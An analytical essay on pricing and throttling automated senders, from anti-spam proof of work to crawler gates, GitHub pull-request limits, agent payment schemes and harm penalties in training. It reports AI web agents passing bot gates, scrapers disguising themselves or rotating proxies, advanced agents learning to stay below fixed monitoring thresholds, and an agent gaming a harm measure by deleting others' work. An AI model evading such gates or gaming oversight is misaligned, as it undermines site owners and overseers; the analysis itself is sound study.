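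Many honest senders send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's outgoing mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that 1.56% sent more than four times the average and 0.62% sent more than eight times. A limit of 250 messages a day allows a spammer's machines, which run all night, about 11 an hour. Many people switch on a computer, send their mail and switch it off again, and 13% of the customers exceeded that hourly rate in an hour when they were active.

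The Camram developers thought hijacked machines were a manageable problem because even 1.5 million of them could not produce enough 15-second stamps for all the spam then in circulation. Each machine could make 5,760 stamps a day, so together they could make 8.6 billion, less than a fifth of what was needed. But that would still be enough for one spam email for every three legitimate ones. The developers also suggested raising the number of zeros required if spammers started using hijacked machines, but this would bring back the long puzzles that honest senders can't manage.

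### Easier puzzles for trusted senders

A uniform puzzle fails because it treats all senders alike. Camram's alternative, with the slogan "strangers pay, friends fly free", was a filter that let in mail from people the recipient already corresponded with and from strangers who attached a stamp. It checked the content of everything else.

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, modeled this idea mathematically. Their system has two puzzles, one that takes 350 seconds and one that takes 10. New senders start with the long puzzle, because more than 95% of mail from unknown addresses was malicious. Senders move to the short puzzle after sending enough legitimate emails. If a filter identifies one of their emails as spam, they must solve the long puzzle for each of their next 14 emails.

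Liu and Camp simulated proof of work combined with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. Spammers spent an average of about 349 seconds of computing per email, and honest senders about 52. Without the filter's false alarms, honest senders would have averaged 10 seconds.

The system also worked with a poor filter. When the filter caught only 60% of spammers' mail, they still averaged 348 seconds per email if each catch imposed a 370-second puzzle on their next 10 emails. At that catch rate, a spammer almost never sends 10 emails in a row without one being caught, so the penalty rarely lapses.

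If the puzzle varied by reputation, an honest sender's machine could send about 1,660 emails a day, or 69 an hour. In Laurie and Clayton's July 2004 slides, which use slightly older data, only 0.13% of customers sent more than 1,750 emails a day, and 1% sent more than 73 in an hour. So the share of honest senders who hit the hourly limit would fall from 13% to about 1%.

One objection is that Liu and Camp assume everyone adopts the system at once, which they admit almost never happens. Another is that their filter accounts for most of the reduction in spam. The average user received about 80 spam emails and 45 legitimate ones a day, so a filter that catches 99% of spam would let through less than one spam email a day, equal to just under 2% of the user's legitimate mail. The filter alone would therefore come close to Laurie and Clayton's 1% target. The 99% figure came from companies that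 sell filters, though, and if the filter caught only 60% of spam, the puzzle would matter much more.

### Stamps that cost money

Charging postage avoids the wasted computation of proof of work, because somebody receives the payment. In a 2026 discussion among internet pioneers, one participant recalled an attempt to put "stamps" into the email standards of the 1970s. Levine (2026), in *History of the Economics of the Internet?*, replied that e-postage is one of those "superficially appealing bad ideas that just won't go away".

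Much of the difficulty with email postage is practical. The Camram developers asked who would redeem the stamps, who would tax the income and who would be liable if a stamp were wrongly rejected. Laurie and Clayton's slides put the yearly bill for a one-cent stamp on legitimate email at $91 billion, several times what spam cost American firms and consumers. If recipients kept the money, most people would get back roughly what they paid, but someone would have to process trillions of tiny payments.

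In 2002, Robert Kraut and colleagues tested email postage in two laboratory experiments. Senders who had to pay were more selective and sent fewer messages. Recipients, however, did not treat a higher payment as a sign that a message was important, so the fee did not help them decide which messages to read.

In 2004, Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a refundable charge called an attention bond. A stranger puts down a small deposit to send someone a message. The recipient reads the message and either takes the deposit or returns it. People on the recipient's contact list pay nothing.

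Under a bond, the senders whose messages are least welcome lose the most, and senders usually know whether their messages are welcome. If recipients keep a one-cent deposit for each unwelcome message, a sender who pleases 95 recipients in 100 loses an average of one-twentieth of a cent per message. A spammer who pleases 3 in 100,000 loses nearly the whole cent but, at $50 profit per sale, earns only 0.15 cents per message, so the spammer gives up. Loder and colleagues showed that recipients can in some cases do better with bonds than with a free, perfect filter. The filter only discards unwanted messages, while a bond pays recipients for reading them.

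Rao and Reiley object that attention bonds would reward people for hijacking accounts. A criminal who controls someone's email account could send messages from it to their own address and take every deposit. In 2004, the average hijacked machine at the British provider sent 21,000 spam emails a day. At 0.005 cents each, these earned a spammer about $1. With one-cent bonds, a thief could use the same number of messages to take $210 from the owner's balance. A low limit on the balance would reduce the loss, but stealing deposits would still be an easier way to earn money than spam. More generally, Rao and Reiley criticize proposals to end spam for ignoring how spammers would adapt.

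### What did reduce spam

Mail providers made more progress with methods that act on particular senders, such as blocklists. Blocklists record the network addresses of machines that have sent spam, and receiving servers refuse mail from them. They do not burden other senders, except when a newcomer shares an address with a spammer. By 2004 blocklists had made it hard for spammers to use their own machines, so spammers switched to sending from other people's badly secured machines.

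Providers also limit how many messages one account can send in a day. Most people never reach the limit, but a spammer has to obtain many accounts, and the provider can close each one. Unlike a proof-of-work puzzle, the quota sets the same limit for someone with an old phone as for someone with a rack of servers.

Botnet takedowns had quick but temporary effects. In November 2008 network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian company that hosted the control servers of several botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half within days but recovered over the following months. When Microsoft and the US authorities seized the servers of the Rustock botnet in March 2011, spam fell by about a third.

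Payment turned out to be the most vulnerable point in the spam business. Spammers can replace a website or a botnet cheaply, but a shop selling pills to the public needs a bank to process card payments. In a 2011 study, researchers bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the products they examined. Few banks wanted such customers, and merchants needed time and money to find another. A trademark owner could make a test purchase, report the merchant to the card network and get the account closed.

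This works only where the victim pays by card. Levine notes that spam is now mixed with phishing and malware, whose senders do not need a merchant account. Agents that fill a review queue or a database may not take payments either.

### What an agent's message costs

Spam in 2004 was one text sent millions of times, so the cost of writing it hardly mattered. An agent can look up each recipient and write them a new message, which makes writing the main expense. Companies that host language models charge by the token, about three-quarters of an English word. Prices in 2026 range from well under a dollar per million tokens for small models to tens of dollars for the largest. The table uses three round prices within that range and combines input and output tokens for simplicity.

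| Message | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost | Responses needed at $50 profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text from a small model | 500 | $0.20 | 0.01 cents | 1 in 500,000 |
| Personal text after a brief look-up | 2,000 | $2 | 0.4 cents | 1 in 12,500 |
| Text based on research, from a top model | 10,000 | $20 | 20 cents | 1 in 250 |

The cheapest message costs twice the going price of a spam email in 2004 and a tenth of the highest price spammers once charged. It would be very profitable at the 2004 response rate of 1 in 33,000. The personal text would need nearly three times that rate to be profitable. The researched message would need more than 100 times that rate, which is still only about half the 0.7% that Laurie and Clayton cite as the low end for promotional emails that people had signed up for. Whether it would be profitable depends on how much higher the response rate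 is for a well-informed message than for ordinary spam.

Token costs therefore discourage an operator from sending carefully written messages to everyone, but they don't prevent bulk messages from a small model. A puzzle would add little deterrence. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of $1 a day for a machine, their 346-second puzzle costs 0.4 cents, about the same as writing the personal text. An operator who expects to earn several cents from each message would pay that.

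In the review queue, where a submission can be worth nearly $10 to its operator, the gap is much larger. Even the most expensive message in the table costs less than 3% of the $7.50 Pigouvian charge. To impose that charge through proof of work, the queue's owner would have to set a puzzle that takes a dollar-a-day machine seven and a half days to solve. Proof of work failed against spam, even though spam was an unusually good candidate for it because each message was worth so little to its sender.

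### Proof-of-work gates against AI crawlers

Websites revived proof of work in 2025 to keep out crawlers, which are programs that download pages in bulk, often to collect text for AI companies. Slashdot reported in March 2025 that up to 97% of the traffic to some open-source software projects came from AI companies' bots. Many of these projects run on donated servers.

Techaro's *Anubis*, a widely used gate, sits between a website and its visitors and gives each new browser a hashcash-style puzzle. A browser that solves it gets a cookie and doesn't have to solve another for a while. Techaro warns that a site behind Anubis will probably disappear from some search engines, because their crawlers don't get through.

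In early results, only about 3.2% of requests passed the puzzle after the GNOME software project put Anubis in front of its code-hosting site, according to Slashdot. Archive Team, a group that preserves websites and whose own crawlers Anubis can block, explains that the most common AI scrapers can't run JavaScript, the language in which web pages deliver the puzzle. The computation needed to solve the puzzle therefore probably had little to do with the low pass rate. Archive Team adds that a scraper that can run JavaScript and solves the puzzle gets in, because at that point it is "functionally a browser".

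This kind of defence works only until scraper operators add code to solve the puzzles. Corbet, the editor of the Linux news site LWN, expected them to do so as soon as the puzzles got in their way, and gave this as one reason for not adopting such a system. By August 2025, Andy (2025) was relaying news in *Anubis for Debian Server?* that scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles, with a link to a report about the code-hosting site Codeberg. He also mentioned that SourceHut, another code host, had evaluated Anubis and chosen a tool that does not use JavaScript puzzles.

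Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the code of the Linux kernel, ran into Laurie and Clayton's problem. No level of Anubis's puzzles was both too hard for bots and easy enough for readers. Bots had begun to solve the puzzles at level 5, but at level 6 the site was usable "only to extremely patient people". Each level takes 16 times as much work as the one before, so the number of tries rises from about a million at level 5 to about 17 million at level 6.

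Honest visitors may even be at a disadvantage. In replies to Ryabitsev-Prime, one user described a laptop that took more than three minutes to get into a kernel.org site, and mentioned a C program that found the required answer in a tenth of a second. The user did not say whether the two figures refer to the same difficulty, and nobody in the discussion verified them. If the second figure is right, a machine that costs $1 a day could solve the puzzles for a million pages for about $1.16.

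In early 2026, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reported a more systematic test of several defences, alone and in combination, on websites built to attract bots. Anubis stopped all three simple download tools, but none of the three programs that control a real browser and none of the six AI web agents, which included OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Agent. Its success with the simple tools may be partly due to their names, which they send with each request and which Anubis checks before it issues a puzzle.

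Prosopo CAPTCHA, a commercial test for telling people from bots, did better. It blocked all the browser-control programs and three of the six agents. OpenClaw and ChatGPT Agent got through, as did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models tested. The experiment shows which tools can pass a gate, but not whether the puzzles would become too expensive for an operator who visits millions of pages. The calculation above suggests they would not.

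A contributor to the forum thread *anubis works* expects an arms race but argues that computing the hashes will make scrapers more expensive to run and so get rid of at least some of them. A crawler that keeps changing its network address has to do the most computing, because if it appears as a new visitor on each request, it must solve a new puzzle each time unless it carries the cookie along.

Changing addresses has become easy. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the operators of Aisuru, a botnet of at least 700,000 hijacked household devices, had begun renting them out as proxies, which pass on other people's traffic. Scrapers that collect data for AI projects use these proxies to look like ordinary home internet users. Laurie and Clayton worried that spammers would steal computing power, but a proxy customer mainly needs the address and can solve the puzzles on a server elsewhere.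 As with spam, defenders have responded by taking down networks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) describes how Google took down the proxy network of the company IPIDEA in January 2026, which affected millions of consumer devices.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, propose replacing hash puzzles with word puzzles that only a language model can solve at scale. They reject ordinary proof of work because an operator with graphics processors or a botnet can do it cheaply, while some legitimate agents lack the software for it. Their puzzles combine general knowledge with several steps of reasoning, so an agent has to generate many tokens to find the answer. A hijacked television in a botnet can calculate hashes but can't run a large language model, so the operator has to pay for the tokens or steal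 access to someone's model account.

In tests, solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. A web agent called Browser Use passed all the gates on a test website in two to five minutes. Human volunteers took 11 minutes and solved only some of them, so a site with human readers would need another way to admit people. Even for agents, the charge would be small compared with the harm in the review queue. At $2 per million tokens, a puzzle would have to use 3.75 million tokens to cost $7.50.

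The 9.2 is the ratio of the agent's costs to the website's, whereas Laurie and Clayton compared what abusive senders can afford with what honest ones can. An agent that checks a single page for its owner must solve the same puzzle for each request as a crawler that copies the whole site, and an honest service with many customers would hit the limit, as heavier email users did. Kumar and colleagues suggest that websites adjust the difficulty so that only heavy use becomes expensive. To do this, a website needs to recognise an operator that returns under another address.

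## Rate limits and access fees for automated agents

A website that can tell its visitors apart can slow down a heavy user without a puzzle, by counting that visitor's requests and refusing the excess. Services that programs connect to have done this for decades. In 2026 GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, extended such limits from requests to contributions, and some site owners began asking agents to pay.

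### The token bucket

Most rate limits use a method called the token bucket. (These tokens are counters and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that language-model companies bill for.) The server keeps an imaginary bucket for each visitor. The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens per minute. Each request uses up one token, and the server refuses any request that finds the bucket empty. The server stores only two numbers per visitor, the tokens left after the last request and the time of that request. When the next request comes in, it calculates

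tokens now = the smaller of B and (tokens left + r × minutes elapsed).

Here is a run with B = 5 and r = 1, starting with a full bucket.

| Time | Tokens in the bucket | Requests | Accepted | Refused | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 9:03 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 9:04 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 9:30 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

By 9:30 the program had been idle for 26 minutes, but it had saved up only five requests because the bucket holds five tokens. In any period of t minutes the server accepts at most 5 + t requests. The bucket size B therefore limits how large a burst can be, and the refill rate r limits the long-run rate, here to 1,440 requests a day.

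A plain quota of 1,440 requests a day has the same long-run rate, but it would let a program send 1,440 requests at 23:59 and another 1,440 a minute later, when the count resets. The bucket would accept at most seven in those two minutes.

An owner can also require several tokens for a request that uses a lot of computing power. A program that exceeds the limit usually receives status code 429, "Too Many Requests", often with the number of seconds to wait. This is enough to stop a badly configured price monitor, because a program that ignores the message and retries anyway gets no data.

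### Limits per identity, on open items and in total

A separate rate limit for each visitor doesn't limit the total harm, which grows with the number of visitors. An owner who cares about the total can instead set one rate limit that all visitors share, or limit how many unfinished items each visitor may have waiting.

The difference appears when more agents submit to the review queue. Suppose the volunteers can review 50 submissions a day and every identity always has something to submit.

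| Rule | 200 identities | 400 identities |
|---|---|---|
| One submission every four days for each identity | 50 a day | 100 a day |
| One open submission for each identity | 50 a day, up to 200 waiting | 50 a day, up to 400 waiting |
| 50 submissions a day for everyone together | 50 a day | 50 a day |

With a limit on open items, a new submission can arrive only when the volunteers finish an old one, so the inflow matches their pace. However, items wait longer. In a steady queue, the average wait in days equals the number of waiting items divided by the daily inflow. At 50 items a day, the average wait is four days with 200 items waiting and eight days with 400.

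A limit of one open submission per sender protects volunteers less well from work they can reject at a glance, because each rejection lets the sender submit again. If volunteers take an hour to close each bad submission, the sender can submit up to 24 a day.

A shared daily cap limits the total to 50 but doesn't determine who gets the places. If the owner serves requests in the order they arrive, the fastest program can take all 50 just after midnight. Many services therefore combine a large shared bucket, which protects the resource, with a small one for each identity, which prevents one operator from using it all.

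### GitHub's limits on pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. On a public project, anyone with an account can normally send one. A maintainer, who has the right to change the code, reads it and either merges or closes it. In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026), Ashley Wolf, who directs the company's open-source programmes, observed that pull requests had become easier to create but no easier to review.

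On 17 June 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting maintainers limit how many pull requests a user without write access can have open in a project at one time. A user who reaches the limit must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors by adding them to a bypass list, which gives them no further rights. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, a message to the maintainers of the mapping program GRASS GIS, Choinière (2026) writes that the limit can be any number from 1 to 1,000. He left the bypass list empty, partly so that the limit would still protect the project if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account. Since August, organisations have been able to apply one limit to all their projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

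Wolf wrote in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that pull requests that Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, or any other AI agent opens for a user count toward that user's limit. An operator who runs ten agents from one account gets no higher limit than someone who writes all their code by hand. Under this rule, GitHub also does not need to determine whether a machine wrote the code.

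Wolf expects the limit to change what people send as well as how much. A contributor with only a few places has to choose which changes matter most before a maintainer reads anything. But the limit works like a permit that its holder can't sell, so a place can't move from someone with a poor submission to someone with a good one.

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. @IT's Japanese news report *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) gives GitHub's total for the year to 30 September 2026 as 1.3 billion merged pull requests, an average of about 108 million a month. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September, when such requests numbered 110 million.

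Most of that work is probably harmless to volunteers. By September, developers merged about 90% of the pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks, compared with 86% of the rest. These figures include companies whose agents change the companies' own code, where the people who review a change also benefit from it. The externality arises when agents send changes to strangers. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low in quality or AI-generated, and close to a third for projects with more than 50 contributors (Help Net Security, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026).

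GitHub's Wolf acknowledged that a limit in each project "does nothing when someone opens pull requests across hundreds of repositories at once". With a limit of three, an account that targets 500 projects can have 1,500 pull requests open without being refused. Each additional account lets its operator have three more open in every project. GitHub was exploring controls that would work across projects, such as trust signals and rate limits, but had not announced any.

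The company also planned to exempt people automatically if they had an older account, had previously had a pull request merged or belonged to the organisation. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that GitHub introduced the first two exemptions on 28 October. Such rules save maintainers from keeping a list by hand, but they mean the limit applies mainly to newcomers. Wolf had already acknowledged in February that restrictions can be especially hard on first-time contributors who act in good faith.

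### Have the limits worked?

GitHub's evidence consists of three testimonials. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT said reviewers were more willing to look at a pull request when its author had not just opened five to ten bad ones. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew said the limit kept users to a number of pull requests his project could handle, and Vincent Koc of OpenClaw was glad not to depend on homemade anti-spam bots. All three are well placed to judge, but GitHub chose them, and none gave before-and-after counts.

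The maintainers of Apache DataFusion, a database engine, limit anyone without write access to three open pull requests. They introduced the limit after some contributors had sent ten or more in a day (Lamb 2026, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*). The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October, and the number was still rising on 1 December (Lamb 2026, *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*). One account had opened 12 in under three hours, which the limit now prevents.

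The backlog could grow despite the limit because the number of senders was growing. From June to October, the monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request in the project more than tripled. With three open pull requests each, 167 accounts are enough to keep 500 open. Lamb also saw accounts that had sent changes to more than 20 projects within 30 days. The backlog might have been much larger without the limit, but the limit's effect can't be isolated because the project has no comparison group and changed several other rules in the same period.

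One of those other changes clearly shortened the wait for tests. DataFusion used to test every contributor's code on its parent foundation's computing capacity, and in the autumn a test could wait more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved the tests to the contributors' own copies of the project, where they use the contributors' allowances, and waiting times in the main project fell to minutes. This is close to what an economist would advise for that part of the harm, because each contributor now supplies the computing for its own tests. The maintainers can't shift the work of reading submissions in the same way.

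A broader count suggests that a per-user limit would address only part of the problem. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose title or label marked them as slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated work. After removing false matches by hand, they counted 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 authors in 76 projects. The median author had sent one, and the most prolific had sent 52.

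Even a lifetime limit of one pull request per author across all 76 projects would have stopped only 712 of the 1,786 labelled pull requests, or 40%. GitHub's limit is far looser, since it counts only the pull requests an author has open at one time in one project. Some authors may have had other open pull requests that nobody labelled, so GitHub's limit could take effect a little more often than these figures imply.

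The monthly totals were 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July, with no visible drop in the six weeks after GitHub's launch. This is weak evidence against the limits, because Raskin and colleagues did not set out to evaluate them and did not record which projects had switched them on. Two projects supplied 42% of the sample, and the count would also fall if tired maintainers stopped labelling.

### Closing the door

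Some projects went further. The drawing software project tldraw closed all pull requests from outsiders. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* reports that tldraw's creator, Steve Ruiz, asked why he would want someone else to write the code if writing it is the easy part. Danjou also cites another developer's estimate that one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. If each takes half an hour to read, a maintainer needs five hours to find one useful change, and might have produced it faster with the same AI tools.

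Closing the review queue altogether gives a net value of zero, which is much better than losing $2,000 a day with free entry but worse than the $250 gain from a well-set limit. Ruiz in effect argues that this gain has shrunk, because outside contributions have lost most of their value to a project that can generate its own code. Where contributors also report bugs from real use or later become maintainers, closing the queue loses more than this comparison includes.

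curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, did something milder than is sometimes reported. It ended its bug bounty, the payments it made to people who reported security flaws, but it continued to accept reports. According to Danjou, the programme had run for seven years and paid out over $100,000. By the end, fewer than 5% of reports turned out to be real flaws, and seven had once arrived within sixteen hours. Each took hours to check. A bounty is an access fee in reverse, since it adds to the value of sending something. For an operator who can generate a report for a few cents, even a small chance of payment makes it worth sending, and removing the payment takes that motive away.

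By April 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the project had stopped receiving AI slop in its security reports and was getting more and more good reports, almost all written with AI help. The end of the bounty may explain why the slop stopped. Better models probably explain the increase in good reports, and they may also have helped reduce the slop. No project has separated the effect of ending a bounty from the effect of better models.

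Other projects restrict who may contribute or what they may submit. Ghostty, a terminal program, moved toward contributions by invitation. The desktop project COSMIC requires contributors to confirm that a pull request contains no text or code from a language model, according to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests*. Such a ban depends on contributors' honesty or on detecting AI-generated work. In the sample that Raskin and colleagues collected, only 14% of authors disclosed that they had used AI, and some maintainers' only stated reason for a rejection was that the work looked AI-generated to them. Maintainers can apply a numerical limit without knowing whether a contributor used AI, and it leaves room for the good AI-assisted reports that curl came to welcome.

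### Charging agents for access

The designers of the web reserved a status code, 402, "Payment Required", but for decades nobody defined how it should work. Several schemes now use it to charge programs. In x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released as an open standard, the process has four steps:

1. An agent sends an ordinary request.
2. The server replies with the code 402, a price and an address for payment in a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the dollar.
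3. The agent signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server has the payment checked and settled, then does what the agent asked.

The agent needs no account or sign-up form. This avoids much of the practical difficulty of email postage, which required all mail providers to agree.

Milne set up a paid inbox of this kind on his own website. He chose a price of $1, which he thought would make spam uneconomical, but the transactions he shows, from 13 June 2026, cost $0.10 each. His inbox held seven messages, and two of the four payments he lists came from a test program. The trial shows that the mechanism works, but the inbox was too new and had too few messages to show whether the price keeps spam out.

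With the earlier figures of $50 profit per sale and a 0.7% response rate for promotional email, a message is worth about 35 cents to its sender on average. A ten-cent charge would not stop it, even if the text cost 20 cents to write, but a $1 charge would. Ordinary spam earns so much less that either charge would stop it.

People can contact Milne for free on LinkedIn or X. An agent that controls a browser may be able to do the same, in which case its operator can avoid the fee. Charging for one channel limits the total number of messages only if the other channels also charge or have their own limits.

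Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced a similar scheme for reading web pages, called "pay per crawl", in July 2025. A site's owner can admit a crawler free, block it or charge it a flat price for each page. A crawler that receives a 402 reply can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, or it can state in advance the most it will pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner. Crawlers must register with the company and sign their requests cryptographically, so that one firm's crawler can't run up charges in another's name. If a crawler has no billing arrangement, choosing "charge" has the same effect as blocking it.

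In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that its customers were sending more than a billion 402 replies a day. A 402 reply is a demand for payment, and it is counted whether or not the crawler pays. The total therefore measures how often site owners request money, not how much they receive. Independent figures on payments would be much more useful.

Compliance also depends on crawlers identifying themselves. In the same month, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser on sites that had blocked it. Perplexity disputed this. A disguised crawler avoids the fee, so higher fees increase the incentive to disguise crawlers. Sites must then detect bots by their behaviour, which has the same weaknesses as proof-of-work gates.

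Unlike the $7.50 charge on the review queue, the price in such a scheme is meant to earn the publisher income from its articles, so the publisher will set whatever price brings in the most. The harm from one more page request may be a tiny fraction of a cent of server time. A price well above that turns away uses that do almost no harm, such as an agent checking opening hours for one person. A substantial charge is easier to defend for a volunteer project whose servers are close to overload, because each additional request does much more harm.

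### What message fees did on stock exchanges

Stock markets have charged for automated messages since long before current AI agents existed, and economists have measured the effects. Trading programs post offers to buy and sell shares, then change or cancel most of them within moments as prices move. Each message uses capacity at the exchange and at the regulator that watches for manipulation, but brokers who pay only for completed trades pay nothing for messages that don't lead to one.

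In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging brokers for part of its costs in proportion to the number of messages they sent, including order changes and cancellations. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* that the fee reduced messages from trading programs by 30% and widened the bid-ask spread by 9%. The spread is the gap between the best prices at which investors can buy and sell, and they pay it when they trade immediately.

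Malinova and colleagues used records of individual traders to attribute the change to a retreat by programs that sent very many messages. Some of these programs had been useful. A program that keeps offers on both sides of the market has to revise them constantly, and if every revision costs money, it makes fewer offers or leaves a wider margin between its buying and selling prices. The researchers estimated that this activity had benefited small investors who bought and sold at the going price and hurt large institutions that posted their own offers, so the fee also shifted gains from the small investors to the institutions.

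Under the Canadian design, the regulator had a budget to recover, so the charge for each message depended on the total number sent. If messages fall by 30% and the budget stays the same, the charge per message rises by 43%. A charge meant to reflect marginal damage would stay level or fall as traffic declined.

Oslo's exchange introduced a narrower fee in September 2012. A member firm could send up to 70 orders for every order that led to a trade, measured over a month, and paid 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each extra order. Orders that stayed in place for more than a second did not count, and neither did orders that improved on the best price available. A firm with 100,000 counted orders and 1,000 trades would have been 30,000 over the limit and owed 1,500 kroner.

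Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard found in *Throttling Hyperactive Robots* that firms responded to a fee on high ratios of orders to trades by sending fewer orders for each trade. Spreads and the number of shares on offer barely changed, which they thought was probably because useful messages remained free. Milan's exchange also introduced such a fee in 2012, and researchers found that fewer shares were on offer there afterwards.

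Three exchanges in one year are a small sample. Unlike a forum, an exchange knows every member, can bill each one and can tell within a second whether an order was useful. Still, a project that receives pull requests could copy part of the Oslo design by counting how many a contributor sends for each one merged, and tightening the limit only for those with a poor record. GitHub's exemption for people with merged work partly does this. But a ratio does little to limit a sender who appears only once, as the median author in the slop study did.

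### Fees for redundant data and for messages between agents

In a Google DeepMind proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that very general capabilities will first emerge from many specialised agents that trade with each other. They want these agents to trade in controlled markets, with charges for actions that clutter shared information, use a disproportionate amount of computing or add to the risk of a wider failure.

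Tomašev and colleagues use the example of a shared store of text that agents search by meaning when they need facts. If one agent fills it with near-copies of existing entries, every other agent gets worse search results and pays more for each search. They suggest charging a fee for each new entry, calculated automatically on submission from how similar the entry is to verified entries already in the store. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and low for a new, verifiable one.

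Unlike a flat fee, such a charge follows the harm as it builds up. A similar rule for the review queue would charge each submission for the damage it adds, starting at 15 cents for the first of the day and rising by 15 cents with each one after that. The owner would not need to know what submissions are worth to their operators. If the 200 operators arrived in random order and each paid whenever its submission was worth more than the current fee, about 63 would send one. Their submissions would be worth about $467 and do $301 of damage, for a net value of about $166 a day. The best lottery yields about $83 and the correct flat fee of $7.50 yields $250. The rising fee falls short of the flat fee because some early places go to operators with little to gain. Its total revenue would equal the damage done, whereas the flat fee brings in twice the damage done under it.

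A rising fee rewards speed, because operators would send their submissions just after midnight, when the price is lowest, and the fastest programs would get the cheap places. The morning auction described earlier avoids this.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their fee, which is that redundancy is harmful only in some contexts, and sometimes a store should contain several versions of the same fact. They conclude that wider use would require ways of estimating the value of information for each type of problem. A second independent report of a dangerous drug reaction, for example, is valuable because it resembles the first. A fee based on similarity alone would charge heavily for repeated corrections and little for a false entry that happened to be new. Their proposal therefore depends largely on the word "verifiable", and somebody has to pay for the verification.

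The second charge is a very small tax on each interaction between agents. Tomašev and colleagues take the idea from taxes on financial transactions, which economists proposed to calm rapid trading. When another message costs almost nothing, an agent can wear down a negotiating partner with thousands of offers, request the same data repeatedly or probe other agents for weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues also worry about sudden crashes like those that fast automated trading can cause.

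They write that such a tax is "not without risks or downsides" but do not elaborate. One downside, judging by the Canadian fee, is that a charge on all messages also discourages useful ones. Another is that the tax could discourage operators from dividing work among agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, the tax on a single question is negligible, but a job that a coordinator splits among 20 specialists, exchanging 50 messages with each, incurs $1 in tax. An operator could avoid most of that by giving the whole job to one large agent, even if the specialists would do it better. The tax also falls equally on harmless and harmful messages, as email postage did.

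In the proposal, fees and rate limits also serve as emergency measures. Automatic monitors would look for danger signs, such as a sudden rise in the number of transactions between agents. The market would then raise charges or impose rate limits on the fastest agents and, as a last resort, pause all inessential activity. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn where a fixed threshold lies and stay just below it, so they recommend hidden triggers that change over time.

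Keeping the threshold secret makes sense for an alarm. But an ordinary quota is meant to keep everyone below it, so an operator who sends 49 submissions under a limit of 50 has done what the owner wanted. Hidden fees would defeat their purpose, because operators can't weigh a fee they don't know. An owner can publish the quota and the fee and keep only the triggers for an investigation secret.

All these measures need a central operator that can identify agents, set charges and cut off access. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful companies, or the agents themselves, could capture that operator and then disable the controls or turn them against others. Abuse of fees might not be obvious, because a captured operator could exempt its own agents or charge a competitor's agents more and describe either as a correction for harm.

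## Penalties for harm in an agent's training objective

Fees and caps require someone to run a gate wherever agents can do harm. A training penalty avoids this, but the developer has to decide how to measure the harm and how heavily to weigh it.

### Reward minus weighted harm

With a penalty, the total that training maximises over an episode becomes

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T − λ × (H − H₀).

H is the harm the developer measures in the episode, H₀ is the harm in a baseline case, and λ is the penalty weight.

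Suppose an agent files reports in the review queue, and the developer measures harm as the minutes of work waiting for the volunteers. The queue holds 120 minutes of work when the episode starts and 150 when it ends, and the agent's own report added 10 of those 30 minutes. If the baseline is the queue at the start, the agent loses reward for all 30 minutes, including the 20 that other people added. It would also gain by deleting other people's submissions, because that shrinks the queue back toward its starting size. A better baseline is the queue at the end of the same day without the agent, which would be 140 minutes. The agent is then penalized only for the 10 minutes it added. Measuring this baseline directly means running the same day again without the agent, which is possible only in a simulator.

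If a successful report earns 1 point and λ is 0.05 points per minute, the penalty for a ten-minute report is half a point, so the report is still worth filing. At λ = 0.2 the penalty is two points, and the agent learns not to file it. If the developer leaves a harm out of H, the agent receives no penalty for it at any λ.

### Early measures of side effects

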